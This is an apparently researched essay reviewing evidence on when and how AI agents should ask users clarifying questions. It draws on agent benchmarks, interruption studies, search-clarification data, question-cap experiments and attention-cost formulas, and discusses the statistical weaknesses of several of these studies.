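The first row has the clearest pattern. Agents that learned the goal at 10% did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, and by 70% the information no longer helped. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data as CSV, which opens in a spreadsheet. Models that hadn't been told this produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the message came at 10%, they got it right. At 50%, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

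MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% message arrived after the first or second action, and asking early in such tasks means asking almost immediately.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value longer than goal information, until about halfway through a task, because an agent can often find the data itself. In one task that didn't say which table held the customer records, the agents listed the tables and eventually found the right one. This explanation is plausible, but the scores give it little support. On MCP-Atlas, input information provided at the 50% point raised success by 0.03, or about one case in 28. Goal information, which by their account had already lost its value, raised it by 0.04. The two differ mainly at the 10% point, where goal information delivered nearly all of its possible benefit and input information about half.

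After a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, asking about goals or constraints showed a reliable benefit as late as 30% of the way through a task, but only in tasks that agents fail without the missing information. Asking about inputs showed no reliable benefit at any point.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any kind of clarification after the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than never asking. If that were true, an assistant that noticed a choice late in a task should guess instead of asking.

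The paper's own results mostly contradict the claim that late information is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four kinds of information helped even when they arrived 70% or 90% of the way through the task. Agents given a constraint at 90% succeeded in 0.68 of cases, against 0.56 without it. On TheAgentCompany, late input information was slightly better than none. A few results on MCP-Atlas do fit the claim. For example, agents scored 0.25 when they received input information at 90% and 0.33 when they never received it. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors as they converted finished work. Late corrections therefore need care, but the data don't justify a rule against them.

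The late gains on SWE-Bench Pro are uncertain too. Some of its tasks needed only one action when the agent had full instructions, so all five messages came after the first action and the "90%" answer was not late. The messages may also have worked partly as reminders, since agents that got the input information at 10% did better than agents that had it from the start (1.00 against 0.83).

The samples are small. The goal row for MCP-Atlas is based on 18 cases, and its context results, which are not in the table above, are based on five. Some counts are also too high. The counts for SWE-Bench Pro add up to 88 cases, but 18 tasks with three models can produce only 54, and the count for TheAgentCompany has the same problem. Gulati and colleagues say they counted each case once, so the extra cases need an explanation.

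They also never measured commitment. Their closest measure is wasted work, meaning actions before the message that did not appear in the run with full instructions. Wasted work is not necessarily irreversible, and only irreversible work is a reason to ask early. On MCP-Atlas, 38% of the actions before the 10% point were wasted, across all kinds of information. Goal information at that point still kept 95% of its value, presumably because the agents could redo one or two actions.

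Two omissions matter more to a designer than the statistics. First, the information arrived by itself, was always correct and required no effort from the user, so the scores measure the benefit of an answer without subtracting the burden of the question. Second, the missing information was usually something the grader would mark as right or wrong, and nobody had to choose between acceptable options, such as two suitable flights.

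### How often models ask, and about what

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks from TheAgentCompany, in which models could ask a simulated user for the missing information. They warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked its first at 50%.

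That is much too late to ask about goals, judging by the MCP-Atlas results. But goal information made no clear difference at any point on TheAgentCompany itself, so it is hard to say what these models lost by waiting. It also seems harsh to call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", as Gulati and colleagues do, when every task had something missing. Claude asked less often and later, yet succeeded in 11% of its sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking less helps.

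Newer models have replaced all three. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, gave nine models 74 tasks to do in a web browser. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, put each request in that user's words, and answered up to five questions per task. These are the shares of tasks in which the latest models from the same three companies asked at least one question:

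| Model | Finding information | Taking an action, such as booking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 6.4% |

The order is the same as before, although the tasks are too different to show a trend. All three models asked more often when they were about to change something. Much of this was because they were following the user's instructions. In action tasks, the nine models asked (mostly to confirm) in 78% of cases where the user had asked to review the work first, and in 16% of cases where the user had told them to go ahead.

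The nine models often asked poor questions. Of the 609 they asked, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 24% were about something the user had left out. Likewise, *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how well they identified when they needed to ask.

Requiring an agent to ask something before it starts can add steps without improving the result. Li, Cao and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the users' requests, its average completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be chance, and it took 9.5 more steps per task. When it received the original, complete instructions for an action task, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The simulated user had sometimes answered with a condition that was not part of the task, such as a year for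 which the website had no data. Real users may not invent details so readily, but someone who gets a needless question may well feel obliged to come up with an answer.

A different problem arises when the user leaves out a rule. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of 48 tasks with vague or missing goals, context or constraints. They ran each version with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, which are programs that supply a model's context and run its tools.

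When the goal was missing, agents completed only 14% of tasks. When a restriction was missing, they completed 77.5%, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke the restriction every time. Agents run into a missing goal as they work, while nothing in the task alerts them to a missing restriction. They rarely asked about restrictions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the questions they did ask would have raised success by 24 percentage points for missing goals and only 3 for missing restrictions. An assistant therefore can't rely on discovering during the task that its user must not fly through a certain country. It needs to ask an open question about hard requirements in a short survey beforehand.

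The choice of harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did. In one harness, NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Huang and colleagues advise developers to let agents ask about unresolved details before any action that depends on them. They didn't test this advice, since no agent in their experiment got a reply.

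### Interrupting the person

The moment when an answer would most help the task may be a bad time to interrupt the user. Researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed, using software that interrupted people as they worked.

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Sixteen people then corrected documents, summarised videos and looked up publications. In most of the tasks, a news item filled the screen and they had to choose a headline for it. According to the marked steps, the good moments to interrupt fell between subtasks, such as just after a correction, and the bad ones fell within a subtask, such as in the middle of typing. Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments, and people felt more frustrated and more pressed for time and found the software less respectful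 of their work.

Bailey and Konstan (2006) explain that an interruption should be less disruptive at a break between tasks because the person has released the mental resources used for one task and not yet assigned them to the next. Adamczyk and Bailey found no difference in how long the main task took or how quickly people returned to it, though their log recorded events only to the nearest second.

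Even when interruptions don't slow people down, they can be stressful. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people played a personnel manager answering email. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on interruptions, they finished the interrupted rounds in about 20.5 minutes each and the uninterrupted round in 22.8. When interrupted, they made no more errors and wrote slightly shorter emails, but their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. Their ratings of frustration and effort also rose.

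People were just as stressed when the supervisor asked about personnel matters as when the questions were about hot dogs for the company party. So while the traveller is working on her talk, a question about her slides may stress her as much as one about her hotel. An assistant that asked every two minutes would be unbearable, and the experiment doesn't show how people react to two or three questions in an afternoon. Findings on interruptions also conflict. Powers (2019) notes in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* that interruptions can be harmful or beneficial, partly depending on their timing.

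These results should be applied to an assistant with care, because the breaks that mattered were in the person's own work. While the assistant books the trip, the traveller is probably doing something else, and its flight search may end in the middle of her meeting. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, point out that software can reduce the harm by holding an interruption until a better moment in the user's task. An assistant usually can't see what its user is doing. But while people in both experiments had to respond at once, an assistant can leave its question where the user will find it at her next break.

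The question cost therefore varies over the day. Suppose the answer about the flights is worth $8, and answering would cost her $9 while she is rehearsing her talk but $4 afterwards. The assistant should wait until she has finished, as long as the fare will still be available.

### Working through a long task

Before it acts, the assistant should check the steps it expects to take for assumptions. For each assumption, it needs to know how many later steps depend on it and how hard those steps would be to undo. In the presentation, the audience affects nearly every slide and is hard to change. The colour scheme also affects every slide, but the assistant can change it in a second at the end, so it shouldn't ask about it.

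This scan should include search settings such as "direct flights only", which can hide a choice that depends on the user's preferences. The assistant should search broadly, then apply its guesses about the user's taste to the results.

If the goal is unclear, the assistant should ask at once. "Sort out my Lisbon trip" could mean that the traveller wants tickets or a list of options to show her manager. The rest of the task depends on her answer, which she can give without seeing any fares. The MCP-Atlas results support asking about the goal before the second or third action.

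The assistant can put off questions that it may be able to answer by looking. Looking first also improves the questions that remain. In one of Li, Cao and colleagues' tasks, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four bookings failed. An agent that had looked at the site first could have asked about available dates.

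The assistant can put off a question only until the next step it can't easily undo, such as paying, sending a message or deleting a file. When booking a trip, it should ask about the flight before it pays for the hotel, since the flight determines which nights the user needs. When it can choose the order of steps, it should do the reversible ones first, such as reserving a room with free cancellation.

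Developers may have to change how they score agents to get this behaviour. In PersonaCUABench, some users asked to see a draft or a price before the agent sent anything. The automatic check passed only finished actions, so an agent that stopped as requested failed. This accounts for 138 of the 343 action tasks on which agents scored lower than they did with the original instructions. Training an agent to maximise such a score would teach it not to stop when asked.

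When several questions are due around the same time, the assistant should put them in one message. Suppose that $3 of the $5 cost of a question is the interruption and $2 is the effort of reading and answering. Three separate questions then cost $15, and three together cost $9. None of the experiments above tested grouping, and some questions should still be asked separately. If one of the flights lands after the last metro, the assistant should wait for her choice of flight before asking whether she prefers the metro or a taxi. It also shouldn't delay an urgent question about the flight to combine it with one about the hotel that won't be ready for two hours.

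While the assistant waits for a reply, it can continue with work that no answer would change, and long tasks often contain a lot of it. On TheAgentCompany, none of the actions before the 10% point were wasted, because opening a browser and finding the right page are necessary whatever the user wants. The assistant in the Lisbon example could look up the route from the airport to the venue and check whether the hotel serves breakfast before a nine o'clock talk. It should not order a taxi from the airport yet, because she hasn't chosen a flight.

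She may not reply before the fare expires, so the assistant should tell her what it will do in that case: "The $790 direct fare ends at six. If I don't hear from you by then, I'll book it, and you can cancel for free until noon tomorrow." If the ticket were non-refundable, it would be better to pay a small fee to hold the fare, if the airline offers that, or to ask her at the start what to do if the assistant can't reach her.

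## How people respond to clarifying questions

The traveller gets a message asking her to choose between the two flights. She might compare them and pick one, or click the first button to get back to her slides. She might ignore the message, or close the window and book the trip herself. She might also choose a flight carefully and then approve the rest of the itinerary without reading it.

A satisfaction score can hide these differences. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people who had answered an assistant's questions were more satisfied with it and also accepted more of its mistakes. Most other studies with real users come from web search and online shopping, and many predate today's assistants.

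### How many questions people answer before they stop

Tests of systems that ask questions often use simulated users, who never get tired. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, used real people. Each person read about an Amazon product and then, once it had disappeared from the screen, answered questions to help the system find it. Each time, the system asked whether a word or phrase was relevant to the product, and the person could answer yes, no or not sure. After each answer, the person saw pictures of the sixteen best matches and could stop or carry on.

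The system had two versions. One used the correct answer to each question even when the person got it wrong, so it narrowed the search for the product quickly. The other used the person's actual answers, so mistakes steered it away from the product.

| | Correct answers used | People's own answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
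| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People answered almost twice as many questions for the version that worked less well, so a long conversation doesn't show that the user was happy to be asked. With that version, they were also more than twice as likely to say they stopped because they were tired. The extra questions may have tired them, or they may have lost patience because their answers weren't helping, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

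The participants also searched for many products each. The second version had 48 users and 1,833 conversations, so if each conversation was about one product, the average user answered about 800 questions over the whole study, compared with about 220 in the first version. Zou and his co-authors paid participants $2.50 for this. Fatigue after 800 questions is weak evidence of how a traveller would react to three.

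People say they are willing to answer fewer questions than they actually do. About half of those who used the first version said they were willing to answer six to ten. In a similar study, *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 paid workers answered an average of nine questions per product but said they were willing to answer six. The stated number is probably closer to what a shop's unpaid customers would accept.

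The limit of six applies to very quick questions. In the first version of the Amazon experiment, the median answer took five seconds. Choosing between two flights with different prices and arrival times takes longer, and the traveller may have to work out what she wants.

### Wrong answers

With the first version, 73% of answers agreed with the product description, 10% were "not sure", and 17% were wrong. With the second version, 12% were wrong, the same figure that *Learning to Ask* reports. Yet 98% of the first version's users said the questions were easy to answer, so people can answer wrongly even when they find a question easy.

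Some of the mistakes were due to the questions themselves, since people answered a few of them wrong almost every time. An assistant can't spot a wrong answer by how quickly it came, because correct answers took 6.6 seconds on average and wrong ones took 7.1. People took 10.8 seconds on average to answer "not sure", and wrong answers were less common among the slowest replies.

Zou and colleagues found that the error rate stayed about level during a conversation, which is mildly reassuring because errors should rise if people become careless as questions accumulate. But the study was unlikely to catch much carelessness. The researchers recruited only workers with excellent records and excluded anyone whose answers were right about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Tired people could also stop, so the more willing ones answered the later questions.

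These questions were about facts, so the researchers could check the answers against product descriptions, which isn't possible with preferences. If the traveller clicks "direct flight" without reading the price, her answer looks the same as one she thought about for a minute.

### Skipping the question

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied how people respond to clarifying questions when they aren't paid to answer them. For some searches, Microsoft's Bing showed a question above the results with two to five answers to click. Users could ignore it and go straight to the results. The study analysed more than 74 million occasions on which Bing showed such a question.

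The click rates are reported relative to the average, so they show which questions people preferred but not how many people ignored the questions altogether. Questions that would fit almost any search, such as "What would you like to know about…?", got relatively few clicks, while questions that fit only certain searches, such as "Who are you shopping for?", got many more. The largest difference between two wordings was about 500%. The number of answers offered made little difference.

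People were also more likely to click when they typed a longer search or a full question. The click rate for full questions was 1.58 times the average, compared with 0.96 times for other searches. This is encouraging for AI assistants because their users usually write in sentences, although people who type full questions may also have harder problems.

People clicked on clarifying questions more than twice as often for faceted searches as for ambiguous ones. An ambiguous search has several meanings, like the name of a film that is also a song. A faceted search has one subject with several aspects, and the user may want any of them. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning of an ambiguous search is usually far more common than the others, and that the top result already covers it. A user who sees the right result has no reason to answer. This fits the rule that a question helps little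 when the assistant's best guess is probably right.

A skipped question is hard to interpret because the user may have found it annoying, not noticed it, or been happy with the results. When people used Bing's clarifying questions, their searches showed 16.6% fewer signs of dissatisfaction, such as rewording a search within minutes, than Bing searches overall. Zamani and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fully representative, since Bing showed questions only for some searches. People who chose to click may also have differed from those who didn't.

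The way Bing displayed the answers also affected clicks. When the researchers compared versions of a question in which two neighbouring answers had swapped places, both position and width helped to predict clicks, and wider buttons tended to attract more. The answers were short enough to read at a glance, so the effort of reading can't fully explain the effect. If an assistant described the direct flight in two lines and the Madrid flight in one, some travellers might choose the direct flight partly for that reason.

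Users also need to be able to skip questions. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a research review, notes that users can skip a question on a search results page but may not be able to in a voice-only system. An on-screen assistant that stops work until it gets a reply creates the same problem. Its users have to answer or leave, so a high answer rate wouldn't show that they found the questions useful.

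### Good and bad questions

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested how much the quality of a question matters. Their 89 participants searched the web for information on assigned topics, such as a trip to Bellevue, Washington. A high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A middling one asked whether the person needed information about Bellevue, Nebraska. A low-quality one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

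People clicked on an answer about 63% of the time when the question was good, 66% when it was middling and 26% when it was bad. After one bad question, engagement was 61% with a good question later in the same session and 12% with another bad one. This suggests that people judged each question largely on its merits, at least over a few minutes of searching.

Bad questions got more clicks when they came first in a session than when they came later, which is some sign of declining interest. Zou and his co-authors suggest that people pay more attention to the first question they see. People may also have learned from that question what to expect.

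Satisfaction followed the same pattern as clicks, but less clearly. On a five-point scale, people rated sessions with only good questions 3.65 on average, sessions without questions 3.33, and sessions with only bad questions 3.00. The researchers don't mark any of these differences as statistically significant. Sessions with only good questions took longer than those without questions (90 seconds compared with 67), although people found relevant pages at a slightly faster rate in them.

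*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger and earlier study, also found that good questions improved people's searches and their satisfaction. Both bad and middling questions did harm, and people might have done better with no question at all. In the Bellevue study, however, sessions with only middling questions got a rating of 3.63, almost as high as those with good ones. The 2023 study also found that people's engagement depended on how difficult the task seemed and how good the search results were.

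For the Bellevue study, experts and pilot users sorted the questions by quality beforehand. An assistant has to judge its own questions without that help, and it may rate a question as good when the user finds it irrelevant.

### Accepting the result without checking it

The search studies follow people only until they answer a clarifying question and get results. Zheng and colleagues studied what people do next, when the assistant presents a finished recommendation that may contain a mistake.

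In one study, 180 people each did three tasks from a set of six. The tasks were choosing earbuds for cycling, a smart lock, an apartment or a car, planning a night in New York, and arranging a dinner for friends. Half the participants answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half got recommendations straight away.

Each task had three parts, each with one hard requirement and one open preference. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the buyer might prefer to install it personally or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about preferences in two of the three parts. Every question had two possible answers, each with a benefit and a drawback. If the buyer installs the lock, for instance, they save the installer's fee but have to deal with the door themselves if it sticks.

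The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance, at about 200 words each. Each person received three: one met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one requirement. For example, a faulty recommendation might tell a buyer who wanted to fit the lock to go ahead, but also mention that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. The faults never contradicted an answer the person had given. The requirements were on the screen next to the conversation, so a careful reader could find every fault by comparing the two. People then accepted each recommendation unchanged or marked the parts they wanted to change.

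| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

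All these differences are statistically significant. People also reviewed correct recommendations faster after questions (53 seconds versus 76), so missed faults don't fully explain the shorter times.

The questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13, so they made people more accepting overall but hardly any better at telling good recommendations from bad. Whether that is a problem depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two thirds of the recommendations in this experiment were faulty. If only 10 in 100 were faulty and people behaved the same way, with questions they would accept about five of the faulty ones instead of four, and reject about 22 of the correct ones instead of 35. That would be worthwhile for a group dinner, but it could be a bad result for the traveller if the extra mistake is a flight that lands after her talk.

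People were more likely to miss faults in the parts the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the fault was in the remaining part. The group that got no questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance came from faults in the parts people had discussed with the assistant. When people asked for changes, they named the fault in 23% of cases if it was in a part they had discussed and in 37% if it was not.

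Some people noticed a fault and did nothing about it. At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked whether the person had seen it. People who said they had noticed it had still kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected a problem. People may misremember what they noticed, especially after being told the answer.

Of the people who answered questions, 81% agreed at least slightly that being asked made them trust the recommendation more. But their general trust in the assistant was not statistically significantly higher than the comparison group's. The questions seem to have made people more confident in how the assistant handled that particular task, without changing their view of the assistant as a whole.

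### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The group that answered questions also got recommendations that suited them better, which explains some of their extra acceptance. Their recommendations followed their answers in two of the three parts, whereas the researchers chose between the two preferences at random in all three parts for the other group. People who had answered questions asked for a change because of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% in the other group.

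The experiment measures the combined effect of being asked and getting a tailored recommendation, which users of real products also experience together. Measuring how much each contributed would require a third group, whose preferences the assistant already knew and followed without asking. If tailoring alone makes people check less, a designer could get the same effect by inferring preferences accurately instead of asking about them.

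The comparison between parts has a similar weakness, because the parts people had discussed were tailored and the remaining one was not. But dislike of the untailored part can't easily explain the gap in acceptance alone, since every recommendation in this group had one untailored part, wherever the fault was. Zheng and colleagues think that people looked more closely at a paragraph that didn't reflect anything they had said, and also that they treated a subject as settled once they had answered a question about it.

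Some of the time saved may be due to familiarity, since people who had just thought about how to fit a lock could probably read the paragraph about it more quickly. The 55 seconds also exclude the time they spent on the questions, so the whole task may not have been shorter.

The apartment and car choices in the experiment were hypothetical, and people might check more when the choice is real. The result also covers only broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment.

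The researchers asked all the questions before the recommendation, as in a very short preference survey. They chose questions whose answers would change the recommendation, so the questions also resembled those an assistant would ask at a decision it had foreseen. Nobody tested the same questions later in a task, where the risk of missed errors seems at least as great. After the traveller compares two flights and chooses the direct one, she has good reason to think the flight is settled. If the assistant has the wrong day for her talk, she may be less likely to notice than if it had never asked. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should run extra checks on the parts of a task it has asked about, because the user's own checking may be weakest there.

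These results also show how developers can misjudge clarifying questions. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) defines a useful clarifying question as one that leads to higher user satisfaction. The questions in this experiment were useful by that definition, but a developer who measured only satisfaction would not learn that the lock arrives a week late.

### Question fatigue and repeated prompts

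Question fatigue occurs when users answer less willingly or less carefully as questions accumulate. These studies provide little direct evidence about it. The tired users of the Amazon system had answered hundreds of questions, the Bellevue sessions lasted only a minute or two, and participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues answered six questions in all.

None of these studies followed the same people through weeks of using an assistant. Zamani and colleagues had data from a huge number of Bing searches, but they looked at types of question and search, not at how one person's behaviour changed over time. Zou and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results would last or partly reflect the novelty of the system. Someone who patiently answers the first few questions may feel differently after dozens more.

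There is equally little evidence on who tires of questions first. Experts may answer a question faster than beginners, or may resent it more. People probably accept more questions about a house than about earbuds, and more during a day-long task than during a two-minute search. The finding that perceived difficulty affects engagement gives this some support, but none of these studies compared the same questions across experts and beginners, high and low stakes, or short and long tasks.

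People may habituate to clarifying questions as they do to security warnings and cookie banners. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Someone who has dismissed a hundred cookie banners clicks the button before reading the text. OpenAI worries that too many confirmations will train people to approve everything, which is the same process.

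Some of an assistant's messages resemble security prompts more than others. "Allow the assistant to open this website?" is very close to one, because it looks the same every time, "yes" is nearly always the right answer, and "no" stops the work. People can approve it without thinking and seldom suffer for it. A question about which of two flights to book has different content each time, and no single answer is always safe. The user also sees her answer take effect, which rarely happens with a cookie banner.

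People can still answer such questions out of habit. If the assistant always lists its own recommendation first, a busy user may learn to click the first option. The assistant would then record her answers as choices, even though they contain no information about her preferences. A question repeated on every trip, such as window or aisle, also starts to resemble the banner.

Habituation is gradual, however, and can't be the main explanation for what Zheng and colleagues found. Their participants checked less after only two questions per task, though the questions were new each time and participants rated them as useful. An assistant could therefore ask rarely enough to avoid fatigue and still make its users less watchful.

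### Number, relevance, repetition and effort

Irrelevance is the best-supported of the possible causes of annoyance. In both Bing's data and the Bellevue study, relevance distinguished the questions people clicked on from those they ignored. More than a fifth of the people who used the weaker version of the Amazon system said they stopped because the questions were irrelevant. The answers to irrelevant questions in these studies couldn't have helped, so people seem to react to roughly what the value of information measures.

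The effect of the number of questions is harder to isolate. In some sessions of the Bellevue study, every search brought up a question. When at least one of those questions was good, people rated the sessions 3.32 out of 5, compared with 3.65 when they saw only good questions. The sessions also lasted 109 seconds on average instead of 90. But the additional questions were often worse, so the lower rating could come from their number or their quality. The Amazon experiment has the same difficulty, because the people who answered more questions were also making less progress. None of these studies rules out that people would readily tolerate a long series of relevant questions if each had a visible result.

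The effort of answering depends on the kind of question. Participants who answered Zheng and colleagues' two-option questions gave an average of only 2.8 out of 7 when asked whether the questions took extra effort. Zheng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which questions could raise users' trust and confidence but also require more thought. In interviews run by a conversational agent, Hu and colleagues (2024) found tradeoffs between how relevant a follow-up question was, how much information it drew out, and how hard it was to answer. A demanding question may therefore be worth asking if it replaces several easy ones, but answering it takes more effort than a single click. A badly timed question adds the stress of an interruption, whatever its content.

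Repetition is the cause with the least evidence, because none of these studies asked people the same thing twice to see how they would react. It is worth testing, since more than half of the questions current models asked in Li, Cao and colleagues' browser tests were about something the user had already said. This is a guess, but a repeated question probably annoys people at least as much as an irrelevant one, because they can see that their first answer made no difference.

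## Limiting, wording and testing questions

The simplest remedy for needless questions is an interruption budget, a cap on the number of optional questions an assistant may ask during one task. A developer can set a cap without estimating how useful each question would be. But the cap doesn't determine which questions the assistant asks, so an assistant allowed one question could ask about the window seat and then guess about the $270.

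### The cost of one question

Zhang and colleagues measured how often and how well agents ask questions. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3, on 382 customer service tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks covered support for a retailer, an airline and a phone company, as well as online shopping, where the agent started from a request as short as "Find me milks & creams." GPT-5.5 simulated the customer and revealed preferences and other details only when the agent asked.

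Only optional questions count towards the cap, so an airline agent that has reached it can still ask for a booking number, or for the confirmation that company rules require before it cancels a ticket. A message that combines an optional question with a required one also counts. Once the agent reaches the cap, the program blocks further optional questions and instructs the agent to continue with the information it has.

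Two agents can ask equally often and still burden the customer differently, so each question also has a cost:

cost = 1 + e + w

Here e is the effort of reading the question, and w is how avoidable it was:

e = 1 − readability/20

w = 1 − value/10

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is given the conversation up to the question, without the reply, and rates the question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. It rates value by the four criteria described earlier, such as whether the agent could have looked up the answer. A conversation's attention cost is the total for its optional questions.

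Suppose a customer wants to exchange a coat and the agent asks which size they need. If the question gets 16 for readability and 9 for value, its penalty is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.3. If the agent instead asks a customer with only one order to confirm which order they mean, the question is short and clear, so it might get 18 for readability, but only 1 for value. Its penalty is 1 + 0.1 + 0.9, or 2.0, even though it is easier to read than the first question.

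### What the caps saved

The reward in this table is the average score for completing the tasks, out of 100. The last column shows how much of the improvement from asking questions remained under each cap.

| Optional questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward | Share of unlimited reward | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
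| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

Agents that asked nothing kept 72% of the reward, so keeping 86–94% is less impressive than it sounds. Asking freely added 14 points, and limiting agents to one question halved that gain.

Questions beyond the third were the least useful, adding about 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention burden, compared with 3.5 for the average model's questions overall. A three-question cap therefore suits users who would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid one unit of burden. Other users would do better with no cap.

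The best cap also depends on the task. In online shopping, one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a single message could cover size, colour and price. In the other three areas, one question kept only 20–35%. When Zhang and colleagues told shopping agents they could ask up to three questions, the demand on users' attention rose by 10% instead of falling, apparently because the limit encouraged the agents to ask.

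Results varied even more between models than between tasks. For the phone company, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per conversation and gained 31.9 points over not asking, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. If a unit of attention is worth three points of reward, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. Developers should therefore test the cap again when they change models.

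The savings are smaller when the count includes everything the customer had to answer. Agents made about 3.7 required requests per conversation, whatever the cap. If each of these counts as one unit, caps of one, two and three questions saved 38%, 27% and 17%.

Capping agents at three questions worked better than telling them to ask sparingly. The cap reduced the demand on users' attention by 36%, compared with 16% for the instruction, and lowered the reward by a similar amount (2.8 points compared with 2.4).

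Caps also helped less in a separate test on research questions, in which the user held between 2 and 20 clues. On average, caps of one to eight questions reduced the attention required of the user by 16% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. If each unit of attention counts as three points, that was slightly worse than having no cap. An assistant may need many answers to find an obscure document, while a trip like the one to Lisbon involves only a few choices worth asking about.

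### Do people agree with the formula?

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing their attention costs or which method had produced them. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of optional questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from 65% to 85%.

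Nearly all of this agreement came from the value ratings, which alone predicted the more tiring conversation 74% of the time. Reading effort and the number of words in the questions each predicted it 57% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. People seem to have found needless questions more tiring than long ones. However, the paired conversations differed very little in reading effort, so this was a weak test of whether clear wording helps.

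The annotators also only read the conversations and weren't interrupted themselves. Zhang and colleagues had selected pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit. The result supports using the formula to compare two versions of an assistant, but it doesn't show that a cost of 2.0 feels twice as bad as a cost of 1.0.

The formula also depends on the model that does the rating. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human judgements of question value 90% of the time and Grok 4.6 agreed 77% of the time. A developer who uses a different model should first compare its ratings with those of a few people.

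### Reviewing a question before sending it

Zhang and colleagues added a step called memory-guided review to improve the choice of questions. When the agent drafts an optional question, a second call gives the same model the draft, the remaining budget and a memory of the conversation. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the answer is already in memory or a tool can find it.

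The memory keeps the customer's replies word for word. A separate summary records progress and what the tools have found, with links to the evidence. This should stop the agent from confusing facts with preferences, such as by assuming the customer wants a larger coat because one is in stock.

With the same caps, the review reduced the attention cost by a further 13% and the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. The review added about 1.8 model calls and eight seconds per conversation.

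The memory seems to matter more than the review itself. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates. In the phone-company tasks, GPT-6 Astra's rate of repeated questions about the phone line was 36% without memory and 1% with it. Including more of the recent conversation in the review lowered the rate only to 18%.

In online shopping, the review blocked many questions it should have allowed. It treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences, so it took a list of waist sizes as showing which size to buy. The share of conversations with no questions rose from 11% to 27%. The researchers then required the review to justify each block, for example by citing an earlier answer. With three GPT models, the reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2. They used this rule only for shopping, because during development it appeared to lower the reward on the retailer's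 tasks.

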